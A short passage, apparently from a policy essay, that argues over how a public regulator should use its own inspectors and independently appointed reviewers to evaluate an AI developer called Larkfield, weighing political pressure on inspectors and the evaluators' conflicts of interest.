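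Public inspectors make mistakes too, as the AI Security Institute's tests showed, and ministers may press them to treat a favoured company leniently or one they dislike harshly. An outside reviewer's published findings would make such pressure more visible.

Public staff could sensibly run the most dangerous tests and follow developers from one release to the next. They could bring in skilled persons for large, occasional jobs, such as searching Larkfield's records, or to check the public team's own work. The regulator should appoint those reviewers itself. Approving Larkfield's candidate would be quicker, but it would give the few qualified evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with Larkfield.
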